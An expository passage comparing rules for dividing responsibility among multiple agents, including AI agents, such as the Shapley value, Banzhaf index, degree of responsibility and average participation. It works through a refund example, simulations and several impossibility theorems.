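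Weights can express the view that one agent's failure was worse than another's. A and B took part in the same parts of the harm, so with weights of 2 and 1, A's share is twice B's. But A's share is almost three times C's, because A is also responsible for part of the 30. A weight of 2 therefore doesn't always mean twice the share, and a judge who wants A's share to be twice C's has to choose a different weight.

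Weighting also can't assign an agent responsibility for harm that did not depend on it. C's share of the 30 is zero whatever its weight, however badly it behaved.

The axioms don't determine the weights, which is a serious weakness. In the refund case, a judge can choose positive weights to produce any full allocation in which every agent pays something and C pays less than 90. A judge who has already decided that A should pay 100 and the others 10 each can work backwards to weights of 80, 8 and 11, which give exactly those shares. The weights need an independent basis, such as a published scale for carelessness and recklessness applied before anyone calculates the shares. Otherwise they only justify a decision already made.

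With fixed positive weights, the rule gives up symmetry but keeps full allocation, the null-agent axiom, additivity and contribution monotonicity. Culpability weights, however, are rarely fixed, because the same agent may be reckless in one incident and blameless in the next. Contribution monotonicity then offers weaker protection, because it doesn't constrain how the agent's shares in the two incidents compare.

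### Tracing extreme events in simulations

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value to identify which AI agents drove a simulated system to an extreme event. The three simulations are an economy in which ten agents decide how much to work and spend, a stock market with ten traders, and a social network with twenty users. The harm is a measure of risk, based on how unstable inflation is in the economy, how unstable share prices are in the market, and how polarised opinion is in the network. An extreme event occurs when this measure passes a threshold that experts set.

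Tang and colleagues divide the risk among individual actions and then add up each agent's scores. They find the figure for a set of actions by rerunning the simulation with those actions as recorded and every other action replaced by a safe one. The safe action is to hold one's shares in the market and to do nothing in the network. The figure is how much the risk exceeds the risk in a run with only safe actions, so the figures form a table of caused harm, with actions in place of agents.

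The economy's runs last about 34 steps on average and contain some 340 actions, which form too many sets to examine, so Tang and colleagues average over 1,000 random orders instead. They checked this estimate on versions of the economy and the market with four agents and five steps, which were small enough to calculate the exact values. With 1,000 orders, the estimated and exact scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 for every model. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of scores are in the same proportions.

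Their main test replaces the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measures how far the risk falls. They ran it with five language models, none of them near the frontier by late 2026, and compared the Shapley value with random scores and three other methods. The Shapley value did best in 24 of the 30 comparisons. In the market, replacing ten actions cut the risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the model. But in the economy run by the model Qwen-Plus, replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32%, although the other methods did even worse.

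That result does not contradict the axioms. A Shapley score averages what an action adds across all possible sets of other actions, while the test removes a few actions from one set, so high scores don't guarantee that the removal will help. An engineer who wants to know which three actions to block should test the removal directly, as Tang and colleagues did, and use the scores to choose which actions to test.

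The scores suggest that a few agents accounted for much of the risk, especially in the economy. In one market run, a trader told to follow a short-term strategy contributed a lot of risk, and one told to invest for the long term contributed little. The scores also suggest that most of the risk in the economy built up well before the extreme event, but in the other two simulations it usually appeared just before. The results for each setting come from only five runs, all of which ended in an extreme event.

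Tang and colleagues invoke full allocation, symmetry, the null-agent axiom and linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, and conclude that these guarantee a unique and fair attribution. That guarantee applies only to dividing responsibility from a given table. The table itself depends partly on which safe actions the experts chose, and on a replay in which agents cannot change their later decisions in response to a different past. The axioms also ensure fairness between actions, not between agents. Suppose A's mistake in the refund case had consisted of two steps, both necessary for the loss. Scoring the steps separately and adding the scores would assign A 65 instead of 45, the same result as if a judge had doubled A's weight.

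### Responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to agents whose actions have uncertain results. In their example, two cars are on a snowy road and neither brakes. They assign each group of cars the lowest crash probability that the other cars could have achieved while the group behaved as it did. This probability is 1 for both cars together. It is 0.6 for the first car alone, because the second could have braked but would have failed to stop 60% of the time. It is 0.2 for the second car alone and 0.12 for the empty group.

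The first car therefore adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it comes first in the order and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it comes second. Its share is the average, 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.24. Mu and Najib also extend a formal language for describing such systems, so that a program can check whether an agent's responsibility stays within a set limit. They prove that the memory this check needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. They do not test the method on working AI agents.

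Mu and Najib prove that their measure satisfies full allocation, symmetry and the null-agent axiom. They also state a version of additivity: if two harms can't both happen and the agents could have avoided both, an agent's responsibility for "one or the other" equals the sum of its responsibilities for each. The additivity claim is false. Suppose one agent issues a faulty payment, and a second agent, which only chooses whether stranger X or stranger Y receives it, sends it to X.

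| Harm | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| X received the money | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y received the money | 0 | 0 |
| Either X or Y received the money | 1 | 0 |

Either agent could have kept the money from X, so they share responsibility for that harm equally. Only the first agent could have kept it from both strangers, so it has all the responsibility for the broader harm, although its responsibilities for the two separate harms add up to only 1/2. The second agent's responsibility falls from 1/2 for the money reaching X to 0 for the broader harm, which refutes another of Mu and Najib's results, that an agent's responsibility never falls when we describe an avoidable harm more broadly.

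The Shapley value is additive, so the mistake is in the table. Mu and Najib let the other agents choose their best response to each harm separately, and the second agent's best way to protect X is to pay Y. The figures for the two harms therefore don't add up to the figures for the combined harm. If the alternative is instead a fixed standard of good conduct, such as the due care assumed in the refund case, it is the same for every harm and the figures add up.

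## Whether shares must add up to the whole harm

The Shapley value assigns A, B and C shares of 45, 45 and 30, which add up to the 120 that the company lost. Suppose instead that the spending cap failed because of a hardware fault that no agent could have prevented, so C no longer has a share. A and B behaved exactly as before and the company lost just as much, but the two of them now split the whole loss, and A's share rises from 45 to 60. If the share measures A's responsibility, A has become more responsible only because no agent is responsible for the cap's failure.

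### The pie fallacy

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to this way of thinking in 1985. He argued that talk of "sharing" responsibility suggests there is a fixed amount of it, so that each person has less when more people are involved. He denied that this ever happens. Philosophers who agree with him call the assumption of a fixed amount the "pie fallacy".

The two campers from the Restatement show why the objection is attractive. If Rosaria's fire had been the only one, she would have been fully responsible for the destruction of the lodge. Vincenzo's fire doesn't change what she did, what she could have foreseen, or the fact that her fire was enough to destroy the lodge. So she is still fully responsible, and by the same reasoning so is he.

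It is harder to say this when neither act would have been enough alone. *Who is responsible* describes what it calls "the radical solution" for two people who kill someone together, each relying on the other's help. Someone who pushes a victim off a cliff relies on gravity, and nobody thinks this reduces the pusher's responsibility. If we treat the partner's help as a background condition too, each killer is as responsible as someone acting alone.

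Other critics of the pie don't go that far. They accept that an act that needed help only partly caused the harm, so the agent may be only partly responsible. But they think it makes no difference whether the help came from a person or a bolt of lightning. On their view, A's responsibility may well be less than full, but it can't fall from 60 to 45 just because an agent turns out to have been in charge of the failed cap.

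The usual reply is that compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed sum. The company lost 120, so collecting 330, the sum of what A, B and C could each have prevented alone, would overpay it by 210. Joint and several liability fits both ideas, since each firm owes the victim the entire loss but the victim can collect it only once. Fines don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a regulator can fine each of three firms as much as it would have fined any one of them alone.

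Full allocation is therefore easy to defend for money owed but much harder for blame. Friedenberg and Halpern apply it to blame when they divide the committee's 0.390 among its seven members. Someone who thinks each member is fully to blame for the rejected bill has no reason to accept that the seven figures must add up to 0.390.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure with no fixed total. An agent's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

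1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent alone. An agent that did not cause the outcome gets 0.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to 11/6.

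| Outcome | Degree of responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 1 for each of six voters | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 for each of eleven voters | 11/6 |
| 1001–0 vote | 1/501 for each of 1,001 voters | almost 2 |
| Lodge burns down | 1/2 for each camper | 1 |
| Company loses money | 1 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C | 2 |
| Company loses over $50,000 | 1 each for A, B and C | 3 |

The total can also be less than 1. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy gets 1/2, because the outcome would have depended on her if Billy had not thrown. Billy gets 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds that Suzy's figure depends on which alternative situations the model allows. It also warns that degrees of responsibility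 do not behave like probabilities, even though they too lie between 0 and 1.

Critics of the view that responsibility is a pie would reject many of these figures. They hold each camper fully responsible, while the measure gives each 1/2. When both acts were necessary, the more moderate critics hold each agent partly responsible, while the measure gives each 1. But the measure doesn't treat responsibility as a pie in the sense they object to. Rosaria's figure is 1/2 because a second fire made hers unnecessary, and it would still be 1/2 if lightning had started the second fire.

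Scaling the degrees so that they add up to the harm does not divide the bill well. Like a yes-or-no table of avoidable harm, the measure does not account for how much each agent could have saved, so C would pay either nothing or 40 depending on how the investigator words the outcome.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern do not offer either measure as a full account of moral responsibility, since both leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives.

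### How people divide responsibility

People seem to divide a fixed total of responsibility when they judge two parties, but not when they judge more. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* (Nordbye and Teigen, 2014) reports that in an earlier study by Teigen and Brun, ratings for two actors tended to add up to 100%. With larger groups, people did not divide a fixed total unless the experimenter told them to. In *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco gave that instruction, asking the members of each group to apportion responsibility for a result among themselves.

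Nordbye and Teigen's own study concerned the world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand. Before the match, they asked 30 Norwegian students to imagine four results, a large or a narrow win for either player, and to rate how responsible each player would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Carlsen's average was 5.93 and Anand's was 4.57, for a total of 10.5. Either player might have changed the result by playing differently, so Chockler and Halpern's measure could give each of them full responsibility, for a total of 20. The students' ratings were much closer to dividing a single whole of 10. But the students also rated the players' support teams, local conditions and chance, and any responsibility they assigned to those would add to the 10.5.

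The wording also affected people's judgments. Across the samples, the Norwegian participants held Carlsen more responsible than Anand for both wins and losses, but describing the same results as Anand's wins and losses could change this. An investigator who asks people who they think was responsible may therefore get a different answer depending on whose failure the question mentions.

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) tested larger groups, in which each participant played alongside three computer players. All four counted triangles in complicated diagrams, and the game combined their answers into a group result in one of three ways. After each round, the participant assigned responsibility to each player. These judgments varied with how the game combined the answers, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the other models did. This fits the finding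 that people don't divide a fixed total in larger groups. An incident form that requires percentages therefore imposes full allocation on people who might not have chosen it.

### When nobody is responsible

Some definitions leave some harms with no responsible agent. Under one common definition, an agent is responsible only if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome *whatever the others did*. This is stricter than avoidable harm, which takes the others' actual conduct as given.

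Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, describes three factories that hold 20, 10 and 10 kilograms of a pollutant. They decide simultaneously whether to dump it in a river, where 15 kilograms will kill the fish. The two small factories dump, the large one does not, and the fish die. Given what the others did, either small factory could have saved the fish by not dumping, but neither could have been sure of saving them, because the large factory might have dumped its 20 kilograms. So nobody is responsible, which the literature calls a *responsibility gap*.

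Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures that end in yes or no and in which the agents have perfect information, meaning that everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that such a procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an *elected dictatorship*, which means that, however it runs, it passes through a point where some agent is a *dictator*. An agent is a dictator at some point if it can guarantee a yes from there and can also guarantee a no.

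In a small version of the US Senate, two senators vote by secret ballot, and the Vice President decides if they disagree. When that happens, the Vice President is responsible for the result because he or she decides alone. But if both senators vote yes, nobody is responsible, because a senator who switched to no would only have handed the decision to the Vice President, who could still have chosen yes.

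A university dean who can either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three is a dictator from the start, so the dean is responsible even for what the committee decides. No committee member is ever responsible, because none of them can guarantee a majority.

The easy half of the theorem is that an elected dictatorship has no gaps, because the dictator could always have guaranteed the opposite result. For the other half, take a procedure without gaps and follow it to the first point at which some agent, X, can guarantee a result. Say X can guarantee a yes, and suppose it can't also guarantee a no.

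1. From this point X can act so as to force a yes, while the others act so that X never gains the power to force a no.
2. The procedure then ends in a yes. From this point on, X could not have guaranteed a no, and neither could anyone else, because X was always able to force a yes.
3. Before this point nobody could guarantee anything. So nobody is responsible for the yes, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure has no gaps.

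X must therefore be able to guarantee both answers, which makes it a dictator.

The theorem is less of a concern for harms because it requires a responsible agent for both answers, and only one of them is a harm. In the refund case, A could always have prevented a loss by writing the order correctly, so every loss has a responsible agent. Yet no agent could have guaranteed a loss, so none is a dictator. The theorem matters more when either answer could be wrong, as when several agents decide whether to approve a loan.

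It also fails if there is a third possible answer, since an agent may then be able to block any one answer but not guarantee any. Hidden information changes the result as well. Someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the long one, but it would be odd to hold them responsible when they couldn't tell which was which. If we hold agents responsible only when they knew which action would have worked, a dictator who knows how to bring about either answer still rules out a gap, but Naumov and Tao show that some procedures without a dictator also do so.

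Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a similar theorem about having too many responsible agents in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*. They consider procedures in which agents act one at a time, with perfect information. If no outcome ever has more than one responsible agent, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship, and if there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The converse does not hold, because a procedure with a dictator can still produce outcomes for which two agents are responsible. For example, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill or pass it over a veto. But when Congress fails to override a veto, the President is responsible too, having had the option to sign the bill.

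Full allocation requires the shares of responsibility for every result to add up to exactly one. If each responsible agent counts as fully responsible, then every result must have exactly one responsible agent. By these theorems, that requires an elected dictatorship in procedures of this kind.

### Fragments and higher orders

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees reached a related conclusion in 2018 for groups that judge an option on several criteria. Suppose three judges assess a job candidate on three criteria, and each thinks the candidate fails a different one. The candidate passes each criterion by two votes to one, so the group accepts someone all three consider unacceptable. Hardly any member of such a group can guarantee a result, so Braham and van Hees asked instead whether a member failed to take the action most likely to prevent it.

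Braham and van Hees's theorem also involves *fragmentation*, in which different agents are responsible for different aspects of a result. In an example from Naumov, an assistant removes every applicant with a background in ethics from a shortlist, and the professor then picks someone with no background in AI. The assistant is responsible for the new researcher's lack of a background in ethics, and the professor for the lack of one in AI. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), the theorem shows that a procedure of this type with neither gaps nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship. Fragmentation may be acceptable when a harm splits into parts. The refund loss has a part of 30 and a part of 90, and there is no objection to C being responsible only for the 90.

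Jiang and Naumov study another way to fill a gap, which is to ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose that factories 1, 2 and 3 each have 20 kilograms of pollutant, enough to kill the fish, and choose in that order whether to dump it, each seeing the earlier choices. Factory 1 holds back, and the other two dump. Factory 2 could not have been sure of saving the fish, because factory 3 might have dumped anyway, and by the time factory 3 chose, the fish were already doomed. But if factory 2 had held back, factory 3 would have had full control over whether the fish died, and so would have been responsible if they had. Factory 2 is *second-order* responsible because it could have made sure that some agent was responsible for any death.

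If factory 1 dumps as well, it is third-order responsible, because it could have prevented the gap in second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, at least one agent is responsible at order n or lower. But checking whether orders up to d are enough is hard. Each extra order moves the problem two levels up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that computer scientists believe get steadily harder.

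Allocation rules fill the same gap by first considering what groups could have done. If all three factories dump, only the three together could have saved the fish, so the Shapley value assigns each a third of the harm. Higher-order responsibility holds only factory 1 responsible, even though the other two did the same thing. This gives the victim a single party to pursue, but it violates symmetry and puts the factory that chooses first at a disadvantage.

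### Requirements that clash for group measures

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) drops full allocation and examines which other requirements a measure of group responsibility can meet. It gives each decision a value between 0 and 1, based on how the decision affected the chance of harm, and then combines the values of a group's decisions.

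Their central example has two self-driving cars that meet on a two-lane street. They pass safely if both move to their own left or both to their own right, and crash otherwise. The second car must choose without knowing what the first has done. Three requirements look harmless here:

- an action has the same value in situations that the agent can't tell apart;
- an action that certainly avoids the harm, when every alternative would certainly cause it, has a value of 0;
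- an action that certainly causes the harm, when every alternative would certainly avoid it, has a value of 1.

No measure can meet all three. If the first car has gone left, going left is certain to save the second car, so going left has a value of 0. If the first car has gone right, going left is certain to cause a crash, so it has a value of 1. But the second car can't tell these situations apart, so the two values must be the same.

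Two further clashes involve the requirement that every group have some strategy that is sure to avoid responsibility. If certain harm has a value of 1 and the second car can't tell the situations apart, left and right both have a value of 1, so the car can't avoid responsibility. The other clash is with the requirement that some group be at least partly responsible whenever an avoidable harm occurs without chance. Nothing distinguishes the two lanes, so a measure that treats them alike must give left and right the same value. If one choice avoids responsibility, so does the other, and no one is responsible for a crash. A law requiring everyone to keep right would break the tie, but Hiller and colleagues leave such duties out of their measures.

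They compare three ways of valuing a decision. The *likelihood* measure is how much the decision raises the lowest chance of harm that the group could still achieve. The *risk* measure is the largest avoidable chance of harm that the action could add, across every situation the agent might be in. The *negligence* measure is the action's risk minus the smallest risk among the available actions.

| Requirement | Likelihood | Risk | Negligence |
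|---|---|---|---|
| Same value when the agent can't tell situations apart | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value of 0 for certain avoidance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value of 1 for certain harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some group responsible for every avoidable harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every group can avoid responsibility | Yes | No | Yes |

The likelihood measure meets four of the five but makes an agent's responsibility depend on facts the agent could not have known, which Hiller and colleagues consider unsatisfactory in most cases. The risk measure gives each driver a value of 1 whichever lane it chooses, even if the cars pass safely. The negligence measure gives each driver 0, even after a crash. The risk measure seems the better starting point for compensation, since it at least leaves the victim with someone to claim from. The negligence measure suits a reprimand, which an agent should be able to avoid.

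To combine the values for several decisions, Hiller and colleagues subtract each value from 1, multiply the results, and subtract the product from 1. They reject addition because the total can exceed 1. An operator who twice ignores a machine's warning, with a value of 0.9 each time, gets 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 instead of 1.8. If two operators had ignored one warning each and the values stayed the same, each would have 0.9 and the pair 0.99, so a court dividing a bill between them would still need an allocation rule.

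## Why full allocation can penalise an agent for doing better

Full allocation is easiest to defend when somebody has to pay a bill, but it can make an agent pay more for causing a smaller loss. Suppose A had issued a faulty refund order for half the amount and marked it urgent, so it bypassed both B's check and C's cap. The company would have lost 60 instead of 120. Only A could have prevented that loss, so under the Shapley value A would pay all 60, which is 15 more than its share of the larger loss.

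This violates performance monotonicity, under which an agent is never assigned more responsibility for doing better while the others act as before. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule satisfies performance monotonicity together with full allocation, symmetry and the null-agent axiom.

### The proof

Their proof needs only two agents, who each choose action 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the joint result, where higher is better.

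| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

The best possible result is 2, and the harm is however much the agents fall short of it.

1. Suppose both agents play 0, so they fall short by 2. Either could have reached 2 alone by playing 2. They are interchangeable, so symmetry and full allocation charge them 1 each.
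2. Now suppose agent 1 plays 1 while agent 2 still plays 0. The result improves to 0.9, and the shortfall is 1.1.
3. Agent 2 can no longer change anything, because the result is 0.9 whatever it plays. It adds nothing to agent 1 either, since agent 1 could reach 2 without help. The null-agent axiom therefore sets agent 2's share at zero.
4. Full allocation leaves agent 1 with the whole 1.1, which is more than the 1 it paid for doing worse.

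Agent 1's improvement removed 0.9 of the harm, but it also reduced agent 2's charge from 1 to 0, so agent 1 is charged for all of the remaining 1.1. If the middle action had produced some other result r, agent 1's charge would have gone from 1 to 2 − r, so any improvement smaller than 1 would have increased its charge. The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose any one of ten agents could have prevented a harm of 100, so that each is charged 10. If one of them prevents 80 of it in a way that leaves the other nine unable to prevent the rest, its charge rises to 20.

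The theorem lists symmetry among its axioms, but the same example works without it. When both agents play 0, their shares add up to 2, so at least one agent has a share of 1 or less. If that agent switches to action 1, its share rises to 1.1. Dropping symmetry to give one agent a larger share for its carelessness therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the weighted Shapley values have the same flaw as the ordinary Shapley value.

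### Improvements that get in a colleague's way

Agent 1's switch to action 1 is an improvement only because agent 2 is playing 0. If agent 2 had been playing 2, the same switch would have lowered the result from 2 to 0.9. The Shapley value takes account of both situations. With two agents, agent 1's charge is

½ × (best result agent 1 could have reached − actual result) + ½ × (best joint result − best result agent 2 could have reached),

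where each agent takes the other's conduct as given. Before the switch, this is ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 1. Afterwards it is ½ × (2 − 0.9) + ½ × (2 − 0.9) = 1.1. The first part of the charge falls from 1 to 0.55 because the result is better. The second part rises from 0 to 0.55 because agent 1 has taken away agent 2's chance to fix things.

With more agents, there is one such term for every group of the others. So the Shapley value never increases an agent's responsibility when the agent improves in a way that leaves every group of the others able to do at least as well as before. The conflict arises only when an improvement leaves some group able to do less well, as the urgent order did. One could reasonably think that A should bear extra responsibility for bypassing two safeguards, but performance monotonicity rules this out because it compares only what actually happened.

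In ordinary cost sharing, the equivalent axiom is demand monotonicity, which requires that a user never pay less for asking for more. It causes no such trouble there. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, study rules that are additive and charge nothing to a user who adds no cost, and some of these rules also satisfy demand monotonicity. One is the Shapley value applied to the cost of serving each group by itself. If a jet's owner asks for a longer runway, the cost of the small planes' own runway doesn't change, so only the jet's contributions change. Agent 1's conduct, by contrast, changes how much harm agent 2 could have avoided.

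Triantafyllou and colleagues measure harm against the best possible policy, but the proof doesn't depend on that choice. If an investigator uses a fixed standard of good conduct and sets it at action 2, every figure in the proof stays the same. If the standard is action 1, the example stops working, because the two idle agents fall short by only 0.9 and are assigned 0.45 each, and agent 1's switch brings it up to the standard and reduces its share to zero. This less demanding standard doesn't refute the theorem, since someone could build a new example with an action halfway to the new standard.

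A fixed standard protects an agent that meets it. Such an agent adds nothing to any group, so the null-agent axiom assigns it zero responsibility, and only an agent whose new conduct still differs from the standard can be penalised for doing better. The best-possible measure lacks this protection. An agent may do as well as anyone could with its actual colleagues and still be assigned some responsibility, because with better colleagues it ought to have acted differently.

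Leaving unavoidable harm out of the total, as Mu and Najib do, doesn't help either, because the 2 and the 1.1 in the proof already include only avoidable harm.

Performance monotonicity also covers changes that leave the result equal, so two actions with the same result must carry the same charge. In the earlier example of Rosaria and Vincenzo, either campfire alone would have destroyed the lodge. With Vincenzo's fire burning, the lodge is lost whether or not Rosaria puts hers out. If she puts it out, she adds nothing to any group, so the null-agent axiom sets her charge at zero. Her charge must then also be zero if she leaves it burning, and the same reasoning applies to Vincenzo. Any rule that satisfies both axioms therefore charges nobody for the lodge. This seems a serious drawback for performance monotonicity, which was meant to encourage good behavior, and it is a reason to consider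 rules that satisfy only part of that axiom.

### Three rules that give up full allocation

The but-for rule charges each agent v(i), which is the best result the agent could have reached, given the others' conduct, minus the actual result. The agent's own conduct affects only the actual result, so each dollar by which it reduces the loss also reduces its charge by a dollar. The rule therefore satisfies performance monotonicity. In the proof's example, agent 1's charge falls from 2 to 1.1. The drawback is that the charges can add up to more than the loss, as in the total of 330 for a loss of 120.

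The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to study voting power, averages an agent's contribution over all groups of the others, with equal weight for each group:

share of i = [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one. A adds 120 to the empty group, 30 to C, and nothing to B or to B and C together, so its share is 150/4 = 37.5. B's share is the same, C's is 90/4 = 22.5, and the total is 97.5. This rule does not satisfy full allocation or performance monotonicity. With two agents it is identical to the Shapley value, so agent 1's charge still rises from 1 to 1.1.

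Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a third rule, *average participation*. They call an agent *pivotal* if it adds something to at least one group. The rule takes each group in turn, divides the harm it could have avoided equally among its pivotal members, and then averages over all the groups:

share of i = [1 / (2ⁿ − 1)] × Σ v(G) / (number of pivotal agents in G).

Here the sum runs over every group G that contains i, and agents who aren't pivotal receive nothing. All three agents in the refund case are pivotal. A receives 120 from the group where it is alone, 60 from each of its two pairs and 40 from the full group, for a total of 280. Dividing by the seven groups gives 40. C receives 90 + 60 + 60 + 40 = 250, which gives 35.7 after the same division.

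| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Agent 1 in the proof | A if its order was smaller but urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 45 | 45 | 30 | 120 | 1, then 1.1 | 60 |
| But-for rule | 120 | 120 | 90 | 330 | 2, then 1.1 | 60 |
| Banzhaf index | 37.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 97.5 | 1, then 1.1 | 60 |
| Average participation | 40 | 40 | 35.7 | 115.7 | 1, then 0.73 | 34.3 |

Average participation lowers agent 1's responsibility in the proof by leaving part of the harm unassigned. It assigns 0.73 of the remaining 1.1 to agent 1, nothing to agent 2, and the other 0.37 to nobody.

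### What average participation guarantees

Average participation satisfies symmetry and the null-agent axiom in full, and weaker versions of several others:

- The shares add up to the average of the figures for all the groups, instead of to the whole harm. In the refund case the average is 115.7. It can never exceed the harm, so the rule never charges too much in total.
- An agent never pays more for an equal or better result, *provided that the same agents are pivotal before and after the change*.
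- Under the same condition, an agent's share never falls when the figure for every group that contains it stays the same or rises.
- Also under that condition, take two pivotal agents and compare the groups that contain only one of them. If the figures for the first agent's groups rise by at least as much as those for the second's, so does its share.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that average participation is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, the null-agent axiom, and the first, third and fourth requirements on this list.

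The weaker version of performance monotonicity guarantees nothing in the proof's example, because agent 1's improvement leaves agent 2 with nothing to contribute, so agent 2 is no longer pivotal. Agent 1's charge falls anyway under average participation, but only because 0.9 is a large improvement. If its action had raised the result to just 0.4, its charge would have risen from 1 to 1.07. For this pair of agents, average participation still penalises improvements smaller than 0.5, while the Shapley value penalises those smaller than 1.

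The rule also violates contribution monotonicity. If the company had lost only 90 and any of the three agents could have prevented all of it, each would pay 30 under average participation. C's contributions are the same in the refund case, yet it pays 35.7 because it belongs to groups that could have avoided 120. C's owner could fairly object to paying for part of a loss that C could not have prevented. The rule isn't additive either, since C would pay only 30 in total if the 90 and the remaining 30 were handled in separate inquiries.

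Even a measure with no fixed total, such as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, can give an agent an incentive to do worse, because the agent can lower its degree by being ready to err again. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an assassin who poisons someone's water. The degree of responsibility is 1 if the assassin would have done so only once, but 1/2 if the assassin would always have poisoned the water, because more of the assassin's actions would have had to change to save the victim. The paper's own measures don't count an agent's further mistakes among the changes needed, so both assassins get 1.

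### Five rules against seven axioms

The table below gives Triantafyllou and colleagues' results for the rules discussed so far and one more, *max-efficient rationality*, which assigns as much total responsibility as the group limit allows.

| Axiom | Max-efficient rationality | But-for rule | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total never exceeds the harm | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
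| Full allocation | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| Group limit | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Null-agent axiom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance monotonicity | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |

Counting the entries marked "Yes" is a poor way to choose a rule. Dividing every but-for charge by the number of agents gives a sixth rule, which satisfies every axiom in the table except full allocation. Its charges in the refund case are 40, 40 and 30. It keeps the but-for rule's symmetry and both kinds of monotonicity. It also stays within the group limit because, for example, two of the three agents are together charged at most two thirds of the larger of their individual figures. In the proof, agent 1's charge falls from 1 to 0.55.

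But adding a fourth agent that only keeps a log would cut A's charge from 40 to 30, although nothing about A would have changed. The rule also still charges the two campers nothing. Like the rule that charges everybody zero, it shows that a rule can satisfy nearly every axiom without being informative. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single choice is best and that no ranking of the axioms suits every problem.

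### A supervisor who intervenes at the right time

The theorem shows that the problem must arise in some case, but such cases might be rare. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore tested the rules in a more natural simulated setting. One agent, the pilot, steers across a grid of 64 cells, and another, the supervisor, can override its moves. Reaching the goal adds 1 to the reward, entering an ordinary cell subtracts 0.01, and entering a dangerous one subtracts 0.5. An override replaces the pilot's move with the best available one but subtracts 0.05.

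The pilot deliberately picks the best move with probability 0.4. Otherwise it follows its own policy, which sometimes treats dangerous cells as ordinary ones. The supervisor plans its overrides using an assumed value for that probability, and the researchers varied this value. When the supervisor assumes 0.4, it does as well as any supervisor could with this pilot, so a rule that satisfies performance monotonicity must assign it the least blame at that value.

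The but-for rule and average participation did, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are the same rule here, did not. Under that rule, half of the supervisor's charge depends on how well a flawless pilot could have done alongside it, and every override of a flawless pilot wastes 0.05. A supervisor can therefore reduce that half of its charge by intervening less often than the real pilot needs. In the refund case, B is in a similar position if checking is costly, since its checks are worthwhile only because A makes mistakes.

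This seems more worrying than the two-agent proof, because companies often pair an unreliable agent with a supervisor. But the result comes from one grid with one type of pilot, and the test holds the pilot's behaviour fixed, so it doesn't show how two agents would adapt to each other.

### When several agents have to change together

The second simulation uses the graph described earlier, where four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all fail to choose the lower level. The higher the threshold, the more of them have to change together to avoid the shortfall. Since a group can avoid either the whole shortfall or none of it, the thresholds are enough to calculate the total responsibility each rule assigns, as a percentage of the shortfall.

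| Threshold | Fewest agents who must change | But-for rule | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 0% | 125% | 33% | 100% |
| 9 | 3 | 0% | 75% | 13% | 100% |
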